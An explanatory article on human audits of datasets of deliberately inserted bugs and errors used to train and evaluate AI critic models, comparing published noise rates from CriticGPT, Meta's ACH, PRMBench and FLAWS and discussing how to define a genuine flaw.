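# Human audits of synthetic flaw datasets: estimating how many automatically checked flaws are genuine

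## Why inserted flaws need a human audit

A critic is a model trained to point out flaws in an answer, a program or a text. AI developers build critics because language models now write more code than people can read closely, and because people overlook many of the mistakes in what they do read. To train or test a critic, a developer needs work with known flaws. One common way to get it is to use an injector, which may be a person, a model or an ordinary program, to change a correct or existing piece of work and record the change. The result is called an inserted flaw, though some of these changes do no harm. Datasets of inserted flaws can hold thousands of them, far more than anyone will read. In a human audit, experts examine a sample to estimate how many flaws in the whole set are real.

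Nobody knows where all the natural errors are, which makes these unintentional mistakes by people and models hard to use, even though they seem like better material than inserted flaws. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) ran a critic over ChatGPT training answers that a human annotator had rated "flawless". Where the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of those cases judged that the critic had found something that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, a second annotator gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time, which suggests that a second reader working without critiques misses many errors.

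Unrecorded errors make it hard to score a critic accurately, because the critic loses no points for missing one and a person has to check any that it reports. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, tested a later OpenAI code reviewer on issues that people had already identified, and acknowledged that such a test cannot show whether the reviewer's new findings are correct without more human work. Experts can do that work, but Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, describe accurate labels for errors in long reasoning as expensive and slow to produce. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) presents 1,800 code-review tasks built on bugs that people found and verified in real projects, but even this dataset omits bugs that nobody has found yet.

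Inserted flaws come with known answers, and injectors can make many of them. *SWE-smith* (2025) reports 267 bug-fixing tasks from one software project, the web framework Flask, while an established benchmark built from real bug reports had 11 from the same project.

### The CriticGPT procedure

The best-known critic trained this way is CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that OpenAI described in June 2024. Paid contractors inserted the bugs, a process McAleese and colleagues called "tampering".

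A contractor took a programming question and the code ChatGPT had written in reply, and edited the code to introduce a subtle bug. The contractor then wrote a reference description, which explains the bug as if a colleague had caught it in code review. People later score critiques against this description. The contractor also sampled three critiques of the edited code from an existing critic. If all three caught the bug, the contractor was meant to try a trickier one, but the team did not strictly enforce this rule. The team also replaced the critic with a newer one twice during collection. The same contractor then ranked four critiques of the edited code, three from models and one made from the contractor's own description, and rated on a seven-point scale whether each had pointed out the inserted bug. The team trained a reward model to predict the contractors' overall rankings, and then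 trained the critic to score well with that reward model.

The paper illustrates the process with a Python function that should return *n* empty lists. The first two versions below come from the paper, and the last function is an invented addition.

```python
# ChatGPT's answer: n separate lists
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]

# After tampering: one list, repeated n times
def n_lists(n):
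    return [[]] * n

# A harmless edit of the same shape
def n_zeros(n):
    return [0] * n      # was: [0 for _ in range(n)]
```

When the tampered function returns three lists, appending a 1 to the first puts a 1 in all three. In the original, only the first list changes. That run is a witness, meaning a concrete case in which the altered work visibly fails and the original does not. The edit to `n_zeros` is what programmers call an equivalent change, because the two versions behave identically for any whole number *n*. Python never alters a number in place, so putting a new value in one position leaves the others alone. The edit still looks like the same mistake, and an injector could attach the same explanation about repeated references. A hurried reader could easily get the two cases the wrong way round. A test could also miss the real flaw, since one that only compares `n_lists(3)`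 with three empty lists passes on both the sound and the broken version.

The same illustration contains a second function, `reverse_list`, which returns `input_list[:-1:]`. This drops the last item without reversing the list, and the error was there before the tampering. It may just be a mistake in the illustration, but in a real dataset, a critic that reported it would be right and still get no credit for finding the inserted bug. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), which used models to insert errors into scientific papers, started from peer-reviewed papers partly to limit this problem.

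McAleese and colleagues published no figure for the share of tampers that were genuine bugs, but some indirect evidence is reassuring. The people who made the edits reported a median of five years' Python experience and had to explain each edit, and the inserted bugs that reviewers caught got higher severity ratings than the natural ones. A second, more experienced reviewer also checked a random sample of each contractor's tasks, a median of 14%. But these were critique-comparison tasks. Their form asks whether a critique pointed out "the particular problem described just above", and a reviewer can answer that even if the problem does not exist. For the same reason, the contractors' better agreement on code with a reference bug is weak evidence that the bugs were genuine. The team also trained classifiers to tell tampered code from untouched code, and small ones struggled. That rules out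 crude, obvious edits but not harmless ones, which are also hard to detect.

The difficulty test may even have raised the share of harmless edits, because the edits that pass include both subtle bugs the critic misses and harmless edits it correctly doesn't flag. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of edits are harmless, and that the critic flags a genuine bug in 80% of samples and a harmless edit in 10%, independently each time. The probability of going unflagged in at least one of three samples is then 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49 for a genuine bug and 1 − 0.1³ ≈ 1 for a harmless edit. Among the edits that pass, the harmless share is about 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.49), or nearly 10%, about twice what it was before. Loose enforcement would have weakened the effect, but any filter that keeps what a critic misses tends to raise the harmless share if the critic flags genuine bugs more often than harmless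 edits.

OpenAI did not release the dataset, so outsiders cannot check it. In late 2025, Trębacz and colleagues wrote that CriticGPT had shaped their methods but was not suitable for practical deployment. The CriticGPT paper calls training models to insert the bugs "a natural next step" that might produce bugs closer to those that models make by accident.

### When models insert the flaws

Others took that step within a year. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a set-up where a model injects bugs into a solution and then critiques the result. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, trained a "sneaky generator" to turn correct steps of a mathematical solution into wrong ones, alongside a critic that had to catch them. The method spread to training models that repair code. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software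 Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, had one model both break and repair software. *SWE-growth* (2026) trains a dedicated injector to supply a repair model with bugs.

In such a system, an automatic check accepts or rejects each inserted flaw, and nobody reads every one. The check may be a test run, a compiler comparison or a model's judgement. Chen and colleagues considered manual annotation but dismissed it as too laborious.

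Some automatic checks prove very little. Granger, Khati and colleagues (2026), in *Tricky²*, had two models insert bugs into programs and obtained 8,808 altered versions, which they checked only for syntax and compilation errors. The harmless `n_zeros` edit would pass. They acknowledge that this may introduce noise. In 6,086 of the programs a human bug was already present, so a failing test would not by itself show that the new bug was real either. (They also list CriticGPT among collections of model-generated errors, although people inserted its bugs.)

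A test run is much stronger evidence. In *Diff-Based Code Corruption Using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking*, Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues (2026) sampled ten altered versions of each of 3,438 correct programs and threw out any that passed all their tests, along with duplicates, code that would not parse and versions too far from the original. They kept 12,629. They report no human review of the bugs, and their evidence of quality is that small models improved when fine-tuned on the data. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes 7,358 one-place changes to short Python programs as "real bugs" because each fails at least one hidden test that the original passes. Wei and colleagues also restore each altered file on its own to confirm that it contributes to the failures. In their system, however, the model that inserts the bug also writes the script that runs the tests and the parser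 that reads the results.

Outside programming, there is often no code to run that could confirm a flaw. Chen and colleagues had a model finish the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. They accepted the altered step as wrong if the original led to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered one never did. A valid step would also meet this test if it led the model into a dead end. Xi and colleagues used a model as judge, and it passed 99% of the proposed errors. This pass rate is weak evidence that the errors were genuine, because the judge checked only that the altered text did not announce its own error and did not merely restate a limitation already in the paper. A later filter discarded every error that the inserting model could find again. This is a stricter form of the CriticGPT difficulty test, and it also tends to keep edits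 in which there is no flaw to find.

Even a design that fails its tests may not be buggy. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) assembled 120 pairs of correct and buggy hardware designs, mostly from natural failures of code-writing models, and confirmed by simulation that every buggy design failed its tests. On inspection, six of these designs were functionally equivalent to the correct ones and had failed because of quirks in the simulation, such as an explicit time delay in the code.

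A real change in behaviour is also not always an error. *Verify the Verifier* (2026) studies mutants, which are programs or designs with one small artificial fault. It used a formal tool to establish that 68 mutants changed what a hardware design does, but counted them only as candidates because a change in behaviour need not break any stated requirement. A check against the requirements confirmed 41 of them.

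Better engineering will narrow these gaps but not close them. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) points out that no procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two behave alike. It also cites estimates that between 4% and 39% of all mutants are equivalent to their originals. An automatic check cannot measure its own mistakes either, so somebody has to look at flaws it has accepted and judge them on other grounds.

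### The residual noise rate

The quantity such an audit estimates is the residual noise rate:

residual noise rate = accepted flaws that are not genuine / all accepted flaws

A flaw is genuine if it meets the audit's written definition of a real error. If the automatic checks accept 10,000 flaws and 400 of them are not genuine, the rate of non-genuine flaws is 4%. The most obvious failures are harmless edits, but a reference description can also be wrong. For example, the injector might write that `[[]] * n` crashes when *n* is zero. The bug is real but the explanation is false, so a critic that gave the true cause would seem to have missed the bug.

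The audit estimates what share of the accepted flaws are genuine, so rejected flaws don't count toward the rate. Szalontai and colleagues accepted about 37% of the 34,380 versions they sampled. The 63% they rejected shows how often the injector fails, but not how many of the accepted bugs are genuine. The 4% to 39% range for equivalent mutants likewise describes mutants in general, before any filtering. The rate also excludes genuine flaws that a check wrongly rejects, though these can be numerous. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) examined 65 mutants that an extended set of tests had failed to detect, and found that only 9 were equivalent to the original while 49 contained serious bugs. Rejecting such mutants removes some of the subtlest bugs from a dataset but doesn't affect whether the accepted ones are genuine.

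People easily confuse the residual noise rate with a reviewer's miss rate, the share of genuine flaws that a critic or a person fails to report. Noise inflates the measured miss rate, because a reviewer who correctly says nothing about a harmless edit appears to have missed a bug. The six equivalent designs in Mahmud's collection were 5% of the pairs but accounted for half of the bugs that twelve AI reviewers seemed to miss. Removing those pairs roughly halved the measured miss rate, to about 4%.

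Whether flaws are realistic is also a separate question from whether they are genuine. On 42 designs for which Mahmud had both a natural bug and a mutant, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 natural bugs but only 9 of 504 mutants, although all the mutants had also failed their tests. *SWE-Hub* (2026) makes a similar complaint that trivial changes, such as a flipped comparison, pass every execution check but teach a model little. McAleese and colleagues conceded that even their human-made bugs were distributed quite differently from natural model errors. A pool of accepted flaws could have a residual noise rate of zero and still consist of bugs that no programmer or model would produce by accident. Asking auditors whether each flaw is genuine would not reveal this problem, because detecting it requires comparing the pool with real bugs.

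## What published audits have found

Few teams that build datasets of inserted flaws publish a human check of whether the flaws are genuine. Three papers from 2025 do so in useful detail. They cover bugs in Meta's app code, mistakes in mathematical solutions and errors in research papers, all inserted by language models. The share that failed the check ranged from about 3% to 36%, and much of that spread comes from how the teams filtered the flaws beforehand.

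### Meta's mutants

Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe ACH, a system that writes tests to catch privacy bugs. ACH first creates a bug for the test to catch. It gives the language model Llama 3.1 70B a piece of an Android app, its existing tests and an example of a past privacy bug, and prompts the model to write a new version of the code with a similar bug. ACH keeps this new version, called a mutant, only if it builds and passes all the existing tests. In late 2024 the team ran ACH on 10,795 pieces of code and obtained 9,095 such mutants.

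ACH keeps only the versions that pass the current tests, whereas most of the test-based checks described earlier keep only those that fail. Its purpose is to find faults that the current tests miss. A harmless edit passes every valid test, so this pool was bound to contain many of them. Of the 9,095 mutants, 2,246 (25%) were exact copies of the original code.

ACH therefore has a further automatic check, which Foster and colleagues call the equivalence detector. It uses the same language model to check whether the original and the mutant will always do the same thing. To test the detector, the team judged a random sample of mutants by hand. They aimed for 100 from each of the four products with the most mutants, but dropped those whose original code had since changed, which left 381.

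Of these, 137 (36%) were equivalent changes, ranging from 30% for WhatsApp to 42% for Messenger. The sample seems to contain no exact copies, since the team assigned all 381 mutants to some type of change. With the copies included, roughly half of the mutants that built and passed the tests would be harmless (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.36 ≈ 0.52).

Most of the equivalent mutants were easy to recognise. In 93 of them (68%, although the paper's text gives 61%), the model had only added a comment, such as "Introduce a bug by not checking if the user is inactivated". The assessor had to think noticeably longer about equivalence in only 10 of the 381 cases.

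The 36% describes the mutants before the detector has rejected any. The residual noise rate concerns the ones it accepts, and Foster and colleagues do not report that figure directly. They do publish tables that compare the detector's answers with the human verdicts, from which anyone can calculate it:

share of accepted mutants that are equivalent = missed equivalents / (missed equivalents + correctly accepted mutants)

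With the model detector alone, the share is 72 of 277 (26%). The team then tried two simple rules, which reject exact copies and remove any comments the model added before the comparison. With these rules, the share is 8 of 259 (3%).

Both results need some caution because the totals in their tables differ from 381. The table behind the 26% covers 359 mutants. The breakdown by product shows that the missing 22 were all non-equivalent, and if the detector had accepted all of them, the share would still be 24%. The table behind the 3% covers 451 because it also counts exact copies. For three of the four products, equivalent mutants that the detector had missed are counted as non-equivalent after the comments are removed, although removing the comments should have led ACH to reject them. If the number of correctly accepted mutants really stayed at 205, the share would be 8 of 213, or about 4%.

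Across all of Meta's products, the detector classed 4,660 mutants as non-equivalent, and Foster and colleagues estimate that 3,897 of them probably were. This implies a third figure for the noise rate, 16%. But for one group of products, their corrected count (275) is higher than the uncorrected one (270), which cannot be right.

Two simple rules were far more effective than the model detector, whichever figures are used. The team devised the comment rule after reading these mutants and tested it on the same sample, so it might do somewhat worse on a new one.

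The human standard was also lenient. A mutant counted as non-equivalent if it changed the program's internal state at the point of the edit, even if the change never reached any output. The team chose this standard, known as weak mutation testing, partly because tracing every change to an output takes a lot of labour. Some of the 244 "real" mutants would probably fail a stricter definition too. The team reports no second opinion on the verdicts, and in this part of the study the team did not check whether the mutants violated anyone's privacy.

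Equivalent mutants matter little to Meta because its engineers review only the finished tests, and no valid test can tell an equivalent mutant from the original. A harmless edit therefore only wastes some computing time. In a critic's training data, the same edit would be wrongly labeled a flaw and given an official-looking description. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) leaves equivalent mutants out of its quality measures on the grounds that their proportion is typically negligible. That may be true for some injectors, but Meta's figures show that it can't be assumed. Even for traditional tools that apply fixed editing rules, Foster and colleagues cite typical rates of 10% to 15%.

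### Mistakes in mathematical solutions

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBENCH* to test process reward models, critics that score a solution step by step. They had GPT-4o rewrite mathematical solutions that human labellers had marked as completely correct, adding a particular kind of error to each. The automatic checks removed outputs with the wrong structure but did not test whether the new steps were wrong. The finished benchmark has 6,216 items.

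Five volunteers then reviewed 10% of the items, or about 620. They judged whether each modification was correct and reasonable, and whether it differed from the original solution. Over 92% passed on correctness and over 98% on difference. Up to 8% of the sample therefore failed on correctness, which would be as many as 500 items across the whole benchmark. Song and colleagues don't report exact counts, how often the volunteers agreed, or what happened to the items that failed. In their introduction they credit "professional annotators" with ensuring quality, but in the appendix they describe volunteers with a bachelor's degree or equivalent.

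One of the paper's examples shows how hard the volunteers' job was. The problem asks for a product of cosines, and halfway through, the solution has reduced this to finding sin²(π/8) · sin²(3π/8). GPT-4o's version then introduces the formula for a *sum* of sines. The reference description gives this as the error, and the benchmark marks steps 8 to 15 as wrong.

But the formula is a true identity, and steps 9 to 11 state and apply it correctly, though they are irrelevant to the problem. The actual mistake is in step 12, which gives 2 · sin(π/4) · cos(π/8) as √2, or about 1.41, when the correct value is about 1.31. The description doesn't mention this error. Step 15 gives the correct final answer, 1/8, but also counts as wrong. A critic that flagged only the false arithmetic would have assessed the solution well but would lose marks on most of the steps around it.

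A reviewer could reasonably pass this item because it contains an error and a confused line of reasoning, but one who checked the description and step labels against the mathematics could just as reasonably fail it. The 92% figure therefore depends a good deal on how closely the volunteers read.

Some indirect evidence comes from a separate exercise in which three volunteers took the test on 450 items. They scored 83.8 out of 100, against 68.8 for the best model at the time, so people can evidently find most of what the benchmark counts as errors. The volunteers lost the remaining points through both their own mistakes and faulty labels, and it is unclear from the score alone how many points each accounts for.

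### Errors in research papers

The FLAWS benchmark of Xi and colleagues pairs machine-learning papers with inserted errors, each meant to undermine a key claim. It has 713 pairs, 448 with an error from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 265 with one from GPT 5. Some papers appear twice, once for each model. After all the automatic filters had run, the team checked 59 errors from each model, inserted into the same 59 papers. They judged 53 of the Gemini errors (90%) and 57 of the GPT 5 errors (97%) to be valid. Across both models, they judged 8 of 118 errors (7%) to be invalid.

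In the invalid errors, the altered text only restated an assumption, reframed a simplification the paper had already made, or drew attention to a limitation already implicit in the paper. In an invented example, a paper assumes that its data points are independent. Changing the text to say that the method "requires independent data" may make this sound like an admission of failure, but it adds no mistake. Such edits are the research-paper counterpart of equivalent changes to a program, which leave its behavior the same.

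Xi and colleagues filtered the errors with a model judge that was supposed to reject any that merely restated a known limitation, so it should have caught some of these cases.

Two annotators from a group of three graduate-level machine-learning researchers independently judged each paper in a random subset of 29 of the 59 papers. They agreed on the validity of every error, accepting all 29 from Gemini and 28 of the 29 from GPT 5. Perfect agreement is easier to reach when nearly every answer is yes. The annotators disagreed in 32 of 285 cases (11%) on the harder question of whether an AI reviewer had found the error.

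The subset also contains no invalid Gemini errors. All six are in the other 30 papers, where they make up 20% of the Gemini errors. If the subset was random and the same standard applied throughout, the probability of this is about 1.3%. It could still be chance, since a reader who looks for oddities in a small dataset will usually find some. But Xi and colleagues describe double annotation only for the subset, and a different standard in the other papers would also explain the gap.

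In its discussion of limitations, the paper cites only the subset's single invalid error, 1 of 58 (1.7%). The rate for the full sample is about four times as high. That error was also of a different kind, because a reader could not have identified it from the paper's contents alone.

### Checks that answer a different question

Several other teams report human checks that don't measure the share of accepted flaws that are genuine. In *SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) also used GPT-4o to put errors into mathematical reasoning. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro decide whether each altered solution contained a real but superficially plausible error of the intended type. Gemini accepted 92.7%, leaving 2,995 items. Three volunteers applied the same criteria to a random 10% of the data and agreed with Gemini 93.3% of the time.

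That agreement rate limits how high the noise rate can be, but it is not the share of genuine flaws. If the sample contained only accepted items, every disagreement is an item that a volunteer would have rejected, so the noise rate by the volunteers' standard is 6.7%. If the sample also contained rejected items, some of the disagreements may be genuine flaws that Gemini rejected. In that case the noise rate is at most about 7.2% (6.7 / 92.7) and could be much lower. Li and colleagues could have settled this by reporting the verdicts on accepted items separately.

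Other studies have no independent check of the flaws. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether a critic from a different developer finds errors that a model misses in its own work. According to the study's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, planted 150 errors in them and recorded what it had done. The paper states that nobody independently annotated the errors. In one comparison, the findings from a Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review together matched only 85 of the 150. The other 65 may all be subtle errors, or some may not be errors, and the data cannot show which. The program that matched findings to errors may also have missed some matches, since nobody audited it by hand.

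In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers with Claude's help. Litvak spot-checked them and went through several rounds of revision, but did not check all 100 by hand and concedes that a few may be wrong. At least one AI reviewer caught 93 of the 100, which is weak evidence that those 93 are genuine, because a reviewer has little reason to report a harmless edit. The seven that every reviewer missed were all deletions, and these most need an expert's check. In one paper, for instance, the deleted text included disclosures about whether the researchers had preregistered their plans. Whether that deletion created an error or just a gap in reporting depends on how "error" is defined.

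A critic's detection of a flaw is weak evidence that the flaw is genuine, since critics also object to things that are fine. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) ran AI reviewers on both altered and unaltered machine-learning papers. An automated check judged 67% of leading systems' objections to the mathematics in the unaltered papers to be false. The same benchmark contains 357 inserted errors, which a mechanical validator accepted. The team did a human check on one paper, and only of whether the reviewers had detected its errors. Some of the mildest inserted errors are typos, which many auditors would not count as flaws.

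Recent work on bugs in code mostly either does not address how many automatically checked flaws are genuine or answers a related question. In *WitnessGym*, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent insert bugs into six Java projects and kept a case only if an existing test exposed the bug. This produced 1,300 cases, each with a failing test, which is much better evidence than a model's opinion. They also asked two models to tell the inserted bugs from historical ones, which tests whether the bugs are realistic rather than whether they are genuine. An audit could still find errors, because the agents under test receive a description of the bug's type, and a failing test does not prove that the description is right. Many of the cases are also rewritten variants of the same bug, so one bad insertion could appear several times.

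In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026), three developers with over three years' experience reviewed all 65 inserted performance problems and gave the correct diagnosis in 81.5% of cases. An expert can fail to diagnose a real slowdown, so the other 18.5% is not the share of problems that are false.

Human review can also determine whether a batch of automatically checked flaws needs a full manual check. In *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (2026), researchers review a random 20% of a batch of model-made mutants, and the whole batch goes to manual review if they disagree with the automatic verdicts more than 10% of the time. This guards against very bad batches, but a batch with a 9% disagreement rate would still pass, so the rate is more informative than the fact that a dataset passed.

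Mahmud's inspection of hardware designs is perhaps the nearest recent equivalent for code, but most of those bugs were natural failures rather than insertions.

### Why the rates do not form a ranking

The table sets the three audits side by side. The second and third rows for Meta are the calculations above.

| Audit | Injector | Automatic checks | Sample | Auditors | Not genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
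| Foster and colleagues, before the detector | Llama 3.1 70B | Builds and passes existing tests | 381 | Not described | 137 (36%) |
| The same, after the detector | Llama 3.1 70B | As above, plus a model's judgement of equivalence | 277 | Not described | 72 (26%) |
| The same, with copies and added comments handled | Llama 3.1 70B | As above, plus two text rules | 259 | Not described | 8 (3%) |
| Song and colleagues | GPT-4o | Structure of the output | About 620 | Five volunteers with a bachelor's degree or equivalent | Under 8% |
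| Xi and colleagues, Gemini errors | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Several model filters | 59 | Two graduate-level researchers per paper for 29 papers | 6 (10%) |
| Xi and colleagues, GPT 5 errors | GPT 5 | Several model filters | 59 | As above | 2 (3%) |

The auditors used different definitions of a flaw, so their results do not show that GPT-4o makes better flaws than Llama, or that errors in mathematics are cleaner than bugs in code. In the mathematics benchmark, 1,516 of the 6,216 items contain redundant or circular steps, which Song and colleagues count as flaws although redundancy leaves the answer correct. If a flaw had to make some statement false, many of those items could fail, and the noise rate might be several times higher. Meta's assessors also accepted changes that no user would ever notice.

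The filters matter at least as much. Meta's rate fell from 36% to about 3% with the same injector and human standard because ACH rejected more of the harmless edits. The two FLAWS rows also don't isolate the difference between Gemini and GPT 5, because filtering kept 32% of Gemini's original errors but only 5% of GPT 5's. With 59 errors from each model, the difference between 90% and 97% could also be due to chance.

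The samples also differ in what they represent. Meta's team sampled about the same number of mutants from each of four products, although Messenger had nearly three times as many as WhatsApp. The mathematics benchmark includes 165 items with no inserted error, which test whether a critic accepts an unfamiliar but correct solution. These items should not count towards the share of inserted flaws that are genuine.

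The most useful row for a team planning an audit is probably the one whose automatic checks are most similar to the team's own. It gives a rough first guess at the noise rate, which the team will need when deciding how many flaws to review.

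## Defining a genuine flaw

The auditors in these studies used different definitions of a flaw, so a team planning its own audit should write down a definition before anyone looks at a sample. The question "Is this a bug?" is too vague, because an inserted flaw can fail to be genuine in several ways, and two careful auditors who have different ones in mind will disagree about the same code.

### Five parts that can fail separately

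The record of an inserted flaw is fully correct only if all of these hold:

1. The edit changed how the program behaves.
2. The new behaviour breaks a requirement, either a written one or one that any reasonable user would take for granted.
3. The original met that requirement.
4. The reference description is true.
5. Any labels for the flaw's location, type and severity are right.

An invented function for an online shop shows how each part can fail. Under the shop's rule, orders of £50 or more ship free and all others cost £5 to ship. Amounts are in whole pence.

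```python
# Original
def shipping(total):
    return 0 if total >= 5000 else 500

# Edit A
def shipping(total):
    return 0 if total > 4999 else 500

# Edit B
def shipping(total):
    if total < 0:
        raise ValueError("negative total")
    return 0 if total >= 5000 else 500

# Edit C
def shipping(total):
    return 0 if total > 5000 else 500
```

Edit A is an equivalent change. It alters the program's text, but the fee stays the same for every whole number of pence. If totals could include fractions of a penny, the edit would matter, because an order of 4999.5 pence would now ship free. Equivalence therefore depends on which inputs the program can receive, so an auditor needs to know them.

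Edit B changes the behaviour, since a negative total now causes an error instead of a £5 fee. But the shop's rule doesn't cover negative totals, and many programmers would call the edit an improvement. To count it as a flaw, an auditor would have to name a requirement it breaks.

Edit C is a genuine flaw because customers now pay for shipping on an order of exactly £50. If the injector had started from this version and changed `>` to `>=`, the supposed flaw would have changed the behaviour in the same place, but it would have repaired a faulty original.

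The record of edit C can also be wrong. If the injector writes that customers who spend *more* than £50 now pay for shipping, the bug is real but the description is false. Even if the description is true, the injector might label the bug as a missing input check when it is a boundary error, point to the wrong line, or rate it as critical when it affects only orders of one exact amount.

Type labels need their own check. In *R+R*, Yadav and Wilson (2025) examined 68 samples of security bugs from real projects and found that only 30 had the right type label. Of the 38 samples that contained enough code to confirm the bug and its repair, 21 had the right label and 17 had the wrong one.

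In some audits, reviewers already judge the parts separately. For *LabCompiler* (2026), which tests models on laboratory protocols with inserted errors, five reviewers with doctorates and laboratory experience checked 400 protocols. They judged whether the error matched its category, whether the recorded location was right, and whether the reference correction restored a coherent protocol. They also checked that the rest of the protocol had stayed intact. This last check is worth copying because an injector that accidentally changes something else leaves a second, unrecorded flaw.

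### What a failing test settles

If a test passes on the original and fails on the altered version, the edit has changed the program's behaviour on at least one input, unless the test is flaky, meaning that it passes or fails unpredictably on the same code. A test that fails at random in 10% of runs has a 9% chance (0.9 × 0.1) of passing once on the original and then failing once on an equivalent version. Requiring five passes on the original and then five failures on the equivalent version reduces that chance to about 6 in a million (0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵), as long as the runs are independent. Foster and colleagues accept a test written by ACH only if it passes consistently.

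A failing test shows that the new behaviour breaks a requirement only if the test checks that requirement and nothing stricter. A test that requires a £5 fee for a negative total would fail on edit B, although the shop's rule doesn't require one. Real test suites contain similar cases. For *SWE-Synth*, Pham, Phan and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite parts of Python projects without seeing the original code, and kept the versions that failed at least one test. In one, the model replaced the function `encodebytes` with `b64encode`. Both turn binary data into text, but `encodebytes` also adds line breaks. An existing test failed because of subtle differences in the output, and Pham and colleagues describe the change as a typical misuse of a library. That may be right if other software relies on the exact output, but the failing test alone doesn't establish that any does.

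A test also does not prove that the original program was right. Some teams create tests by running the original program and recording what it returns. Such a test fails whenever the output differs from the recording, even if the difference comes from fixing a bug. If the shop's original code had wrongly added the £5 fee to orders of exactly £50, the recorded test would require that fee, and the corrected version would fail.

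A failing test does not show whether the description or the labels are correct. It can still help an auditor check them, because running the failing input shows what goes wrong.

### An internal change or a visible failure

The definition also has to specify where a change in behaviour must show. In this version of the shop function, the injector has changed only the first value of `fee`:

```python
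def shipping(total):
    fee = 500          # was: fee = 0
    if total >= 5000:
        fee = 0
    else:
        fee = 500
    return fee
```

The edit briefly changes a number in the program, but both branches overwrite it and the customer pays the same as before. This edit is not equivalent under the weak standard in Meta's audit, because it changes the program's internal state. Strong mutation testing is stricter and requires the difference to reach an output. Foster and colleagues use the term "failed error propagation" for a change that the rest of the program masks on every path to an output. They could ignore such masking because ACH writes tests for small units of code.

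The weak standard is a poor fit for training a critic, because a critic that learned from the edit above would learn to report bugs that nobody could experience. A better standard is that a user, or another program that calls the code, must be able to observe the failure.

This rule can be hard to apply, because a function may fail only on inputs that the rest of the program never gives it. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) shows a function that divides by `num_splits` and crashes if it is zero. A reader who sees only this function can't tell whether `num_splits` could ever be zero there, since every caller might check it first.

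Auditors who have the whole program can check whether an input that triggers the failure could reach the code. If they have only a single function, a workable rule is to count as genuine any failure on an input that the function's documentation allows. The team should also record whether the flaw is recognisable from the material the critic will get, because a flaw that depends on a file the critic never sees may be genuine but is a poor test of the critic.

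### Keeping realism out of the question

The volunteers who checked PRMBench, the mathematics benchmark with errors from GPT-4o, answered two yes-or-no questions about each item. The first was whether the modified solution was "reasonable", meaning that it could plausibly occur and was wrong in a way that fit the intended error type. The second was whether it differed from the original solution in its logic or statements.

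A volunteer might answer no to the question about reasonableness because nobody would reason that way, because the solution contains no error, or because the error belongs to another type. Only the second reason means the flaw isn't genuine, and the published pass rate of over 92% doesn't show how many of the failures were for that reason. The instructions are also inconsistent, because they require the modified solution to be "exactly wrong" but define a redundant step as one that can be removed without affecting the solution's correctness. The question about difference can't replace the one about reasonableness, because an equivalent change in new wording would also pass.

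*MPBench* (2025) has a similar problem. Three annotators judged whether the inserted errors in 300 items were plausible and matched the expected type, but the paper gives a single agreement rate of over 95% for both judgements together.

Pham and colleagues asked only about realism. They showed 11 people with Python experience a mix of bugs from GitHub and SWE-Synth, and asked them to label each one "Real" or "Synthetic". Their 377 answers were right 55% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. The participants mistook SWE-Synth's bugs for real ones in 101 of 184 cases.

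This is decent evidence that the bugs resemble those of human programmers, but it can't establish how many are genuine. "Real" in this survey meant that the bug came from a project's history. Participants also saw a fix, an error log and a short description with every bug, and could not answer that there was no bug. A team that cares about realism can ask about it separately, after the verdict, so that it can't affect the estimate.

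### How much the definition matters

Audits of security datasets show how much the definition of a genuine flaw can affect the result. Researchers build many of these datasets by finding commits (recorded code changes) that fixed a vulnerability in an open-source project, then labeling every function the commit changed as vulnerable before the fix. Nobody inserted these flaws on purpose, so the error rates don't carry over to inserted ones. But several teams have audited the same datasets under different rules, which rarely happens with inserted flaws.

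Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, checked 70 functions labelled vulnerable from each of four datasets. They accepted a label if the code was functionally relevant to the reported vulnerability, whether or not an attacker could exploit it, and they counted ambiguous cases as correct. Even so, they found 20% of the sampled labels wrong in Devign, 46% in Big-Vul and 71% in D2A, which relies on warnings from an automatic code analyser. They found none wrong in the sample from Juliet, a collection of automatically generated programs that demonstrate known kinds of vulnerability.

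Juliet's result also depends on the rule, though it looks encouraging for inserted flaws because Juliet's makers also created each flaw along with its label. A quarter of Juliet's functions have an exact copy in the dataset with the opposite label. Croft and colleagues trace this to helper functions that perform an unsafe operation but cause harm only when another function passes them particular values. An auditor who asked whether each function was dangerous by itself would probably have rejected some of Juliet's labels.

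Risse and colleagues used a stricter rule, counting a function as vulnerable only if it was the source of the vulnerability. If programmers could have fixed the problem either in a function or in the code that calls it, only the called function counted. They checked 100 functions labelled vulnerable in Devign and found that 47 met this rule. Croft and colleagues had put the accuracy of the same dataset at 80%.

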